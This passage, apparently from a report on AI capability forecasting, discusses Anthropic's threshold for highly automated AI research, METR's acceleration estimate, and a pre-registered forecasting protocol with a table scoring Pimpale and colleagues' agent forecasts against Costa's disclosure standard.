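Anthropic defines one of its thresholds relative to a trend. Its policy treats AI research as highly automated if the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. "Normal" means both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI.

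METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but its interval extends well above it. If the interval is treated as a probability range, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 40% (calculated for this reference). A company that considers a missed crossing nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on any chance above 10%. METR also attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Zvi, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's founders agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises a report on where the company stands against its policy.

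### A protocol fixed in advance

A developer or regulator that wants to use such forecasts can limit the damage from their errors by settling the procedure beforehand:

- Forecast three to six months ahead, and treat anything beyond a year as a scenario.
- Check how often past results fell inside the method's ranges, and widen the ranges until the coverage is right at each lead time.
- Refit the curve after every major model instead of on a fixed date, and keep the old forecasts so that others can score them.
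- Write down the curve, the data, the elicitation method and the scoring rule before the next results arrive.
- State which forecast or result will trigger a review, and who will carry it out.

The last point does not call for an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such "trip wires" because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their importance once models cross them. They instead recommend triggers for reassessment, such as a system completing software projects of several weeks by itself or the automation of more than half of AI research.

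Costa proposes a more formal standard, with six things that any dated forecast should report. The table compares Pimpale and colleagues' agent forecasts, which are among the best documented, with that standard. The right-hand column is this report's own assessment.

| What to report | Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts |
|---|---|
| The exact target and the population it covers | Clear: the best score on three named benchmarks |
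| The benchmark's version and history, and how to link versions | Benchmarks named, but no method for linking a corrected version |
| The model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget | Detailed for the simple scaffold, less so for leaderboard scores |
| The data that connect the predictor to the score, and how missing data are handled | Good: they chose Elo partly because compute figures were missing |
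| Where the data come from, how far sources depend on each other, and independent replications | Partial: their own runs are separate from leaderboard scores |
| A backtest with fixed rules that still works after the measurements change | Backtest on question-answering tests, not on agent tasks |

The requirements would have exposed several problems described in earlier sections. If a FrontierMath forecast had stated the benchmark's version, readers would have known that scores on the corrected problems could not show whether it was right. A stated computing budget would let readers distinguish gains from better models from gains from longer attempts. Costa accepts that a forecast from release dates can be useful when compute figures are missing. Independent replication is the hardest requirement to meet, since most of the quantitative results in his collection came from METR.

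However, Costa's six items only require disclosure and set no minimum quality. A forecaster could comply by reporting that no replication exists and that the backtest went badly. Costa derived the items from an audit of public records and a literature review, and has not tested whether forecasts that meet them are more accurate. For decisions about safeguards, a forecaster should also report the error at each lead time, a comparison with a forecast of no change, the number of methods tried, and the assumed harm from warning too early or too late.

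The protocol also needs a rule on whether unreleased models count. When developers hold back their strongest systems, public scores understate the frontier, so a correct forecast of it would look too high. Zvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace, whereas its internal models showed a lasting acceleration.
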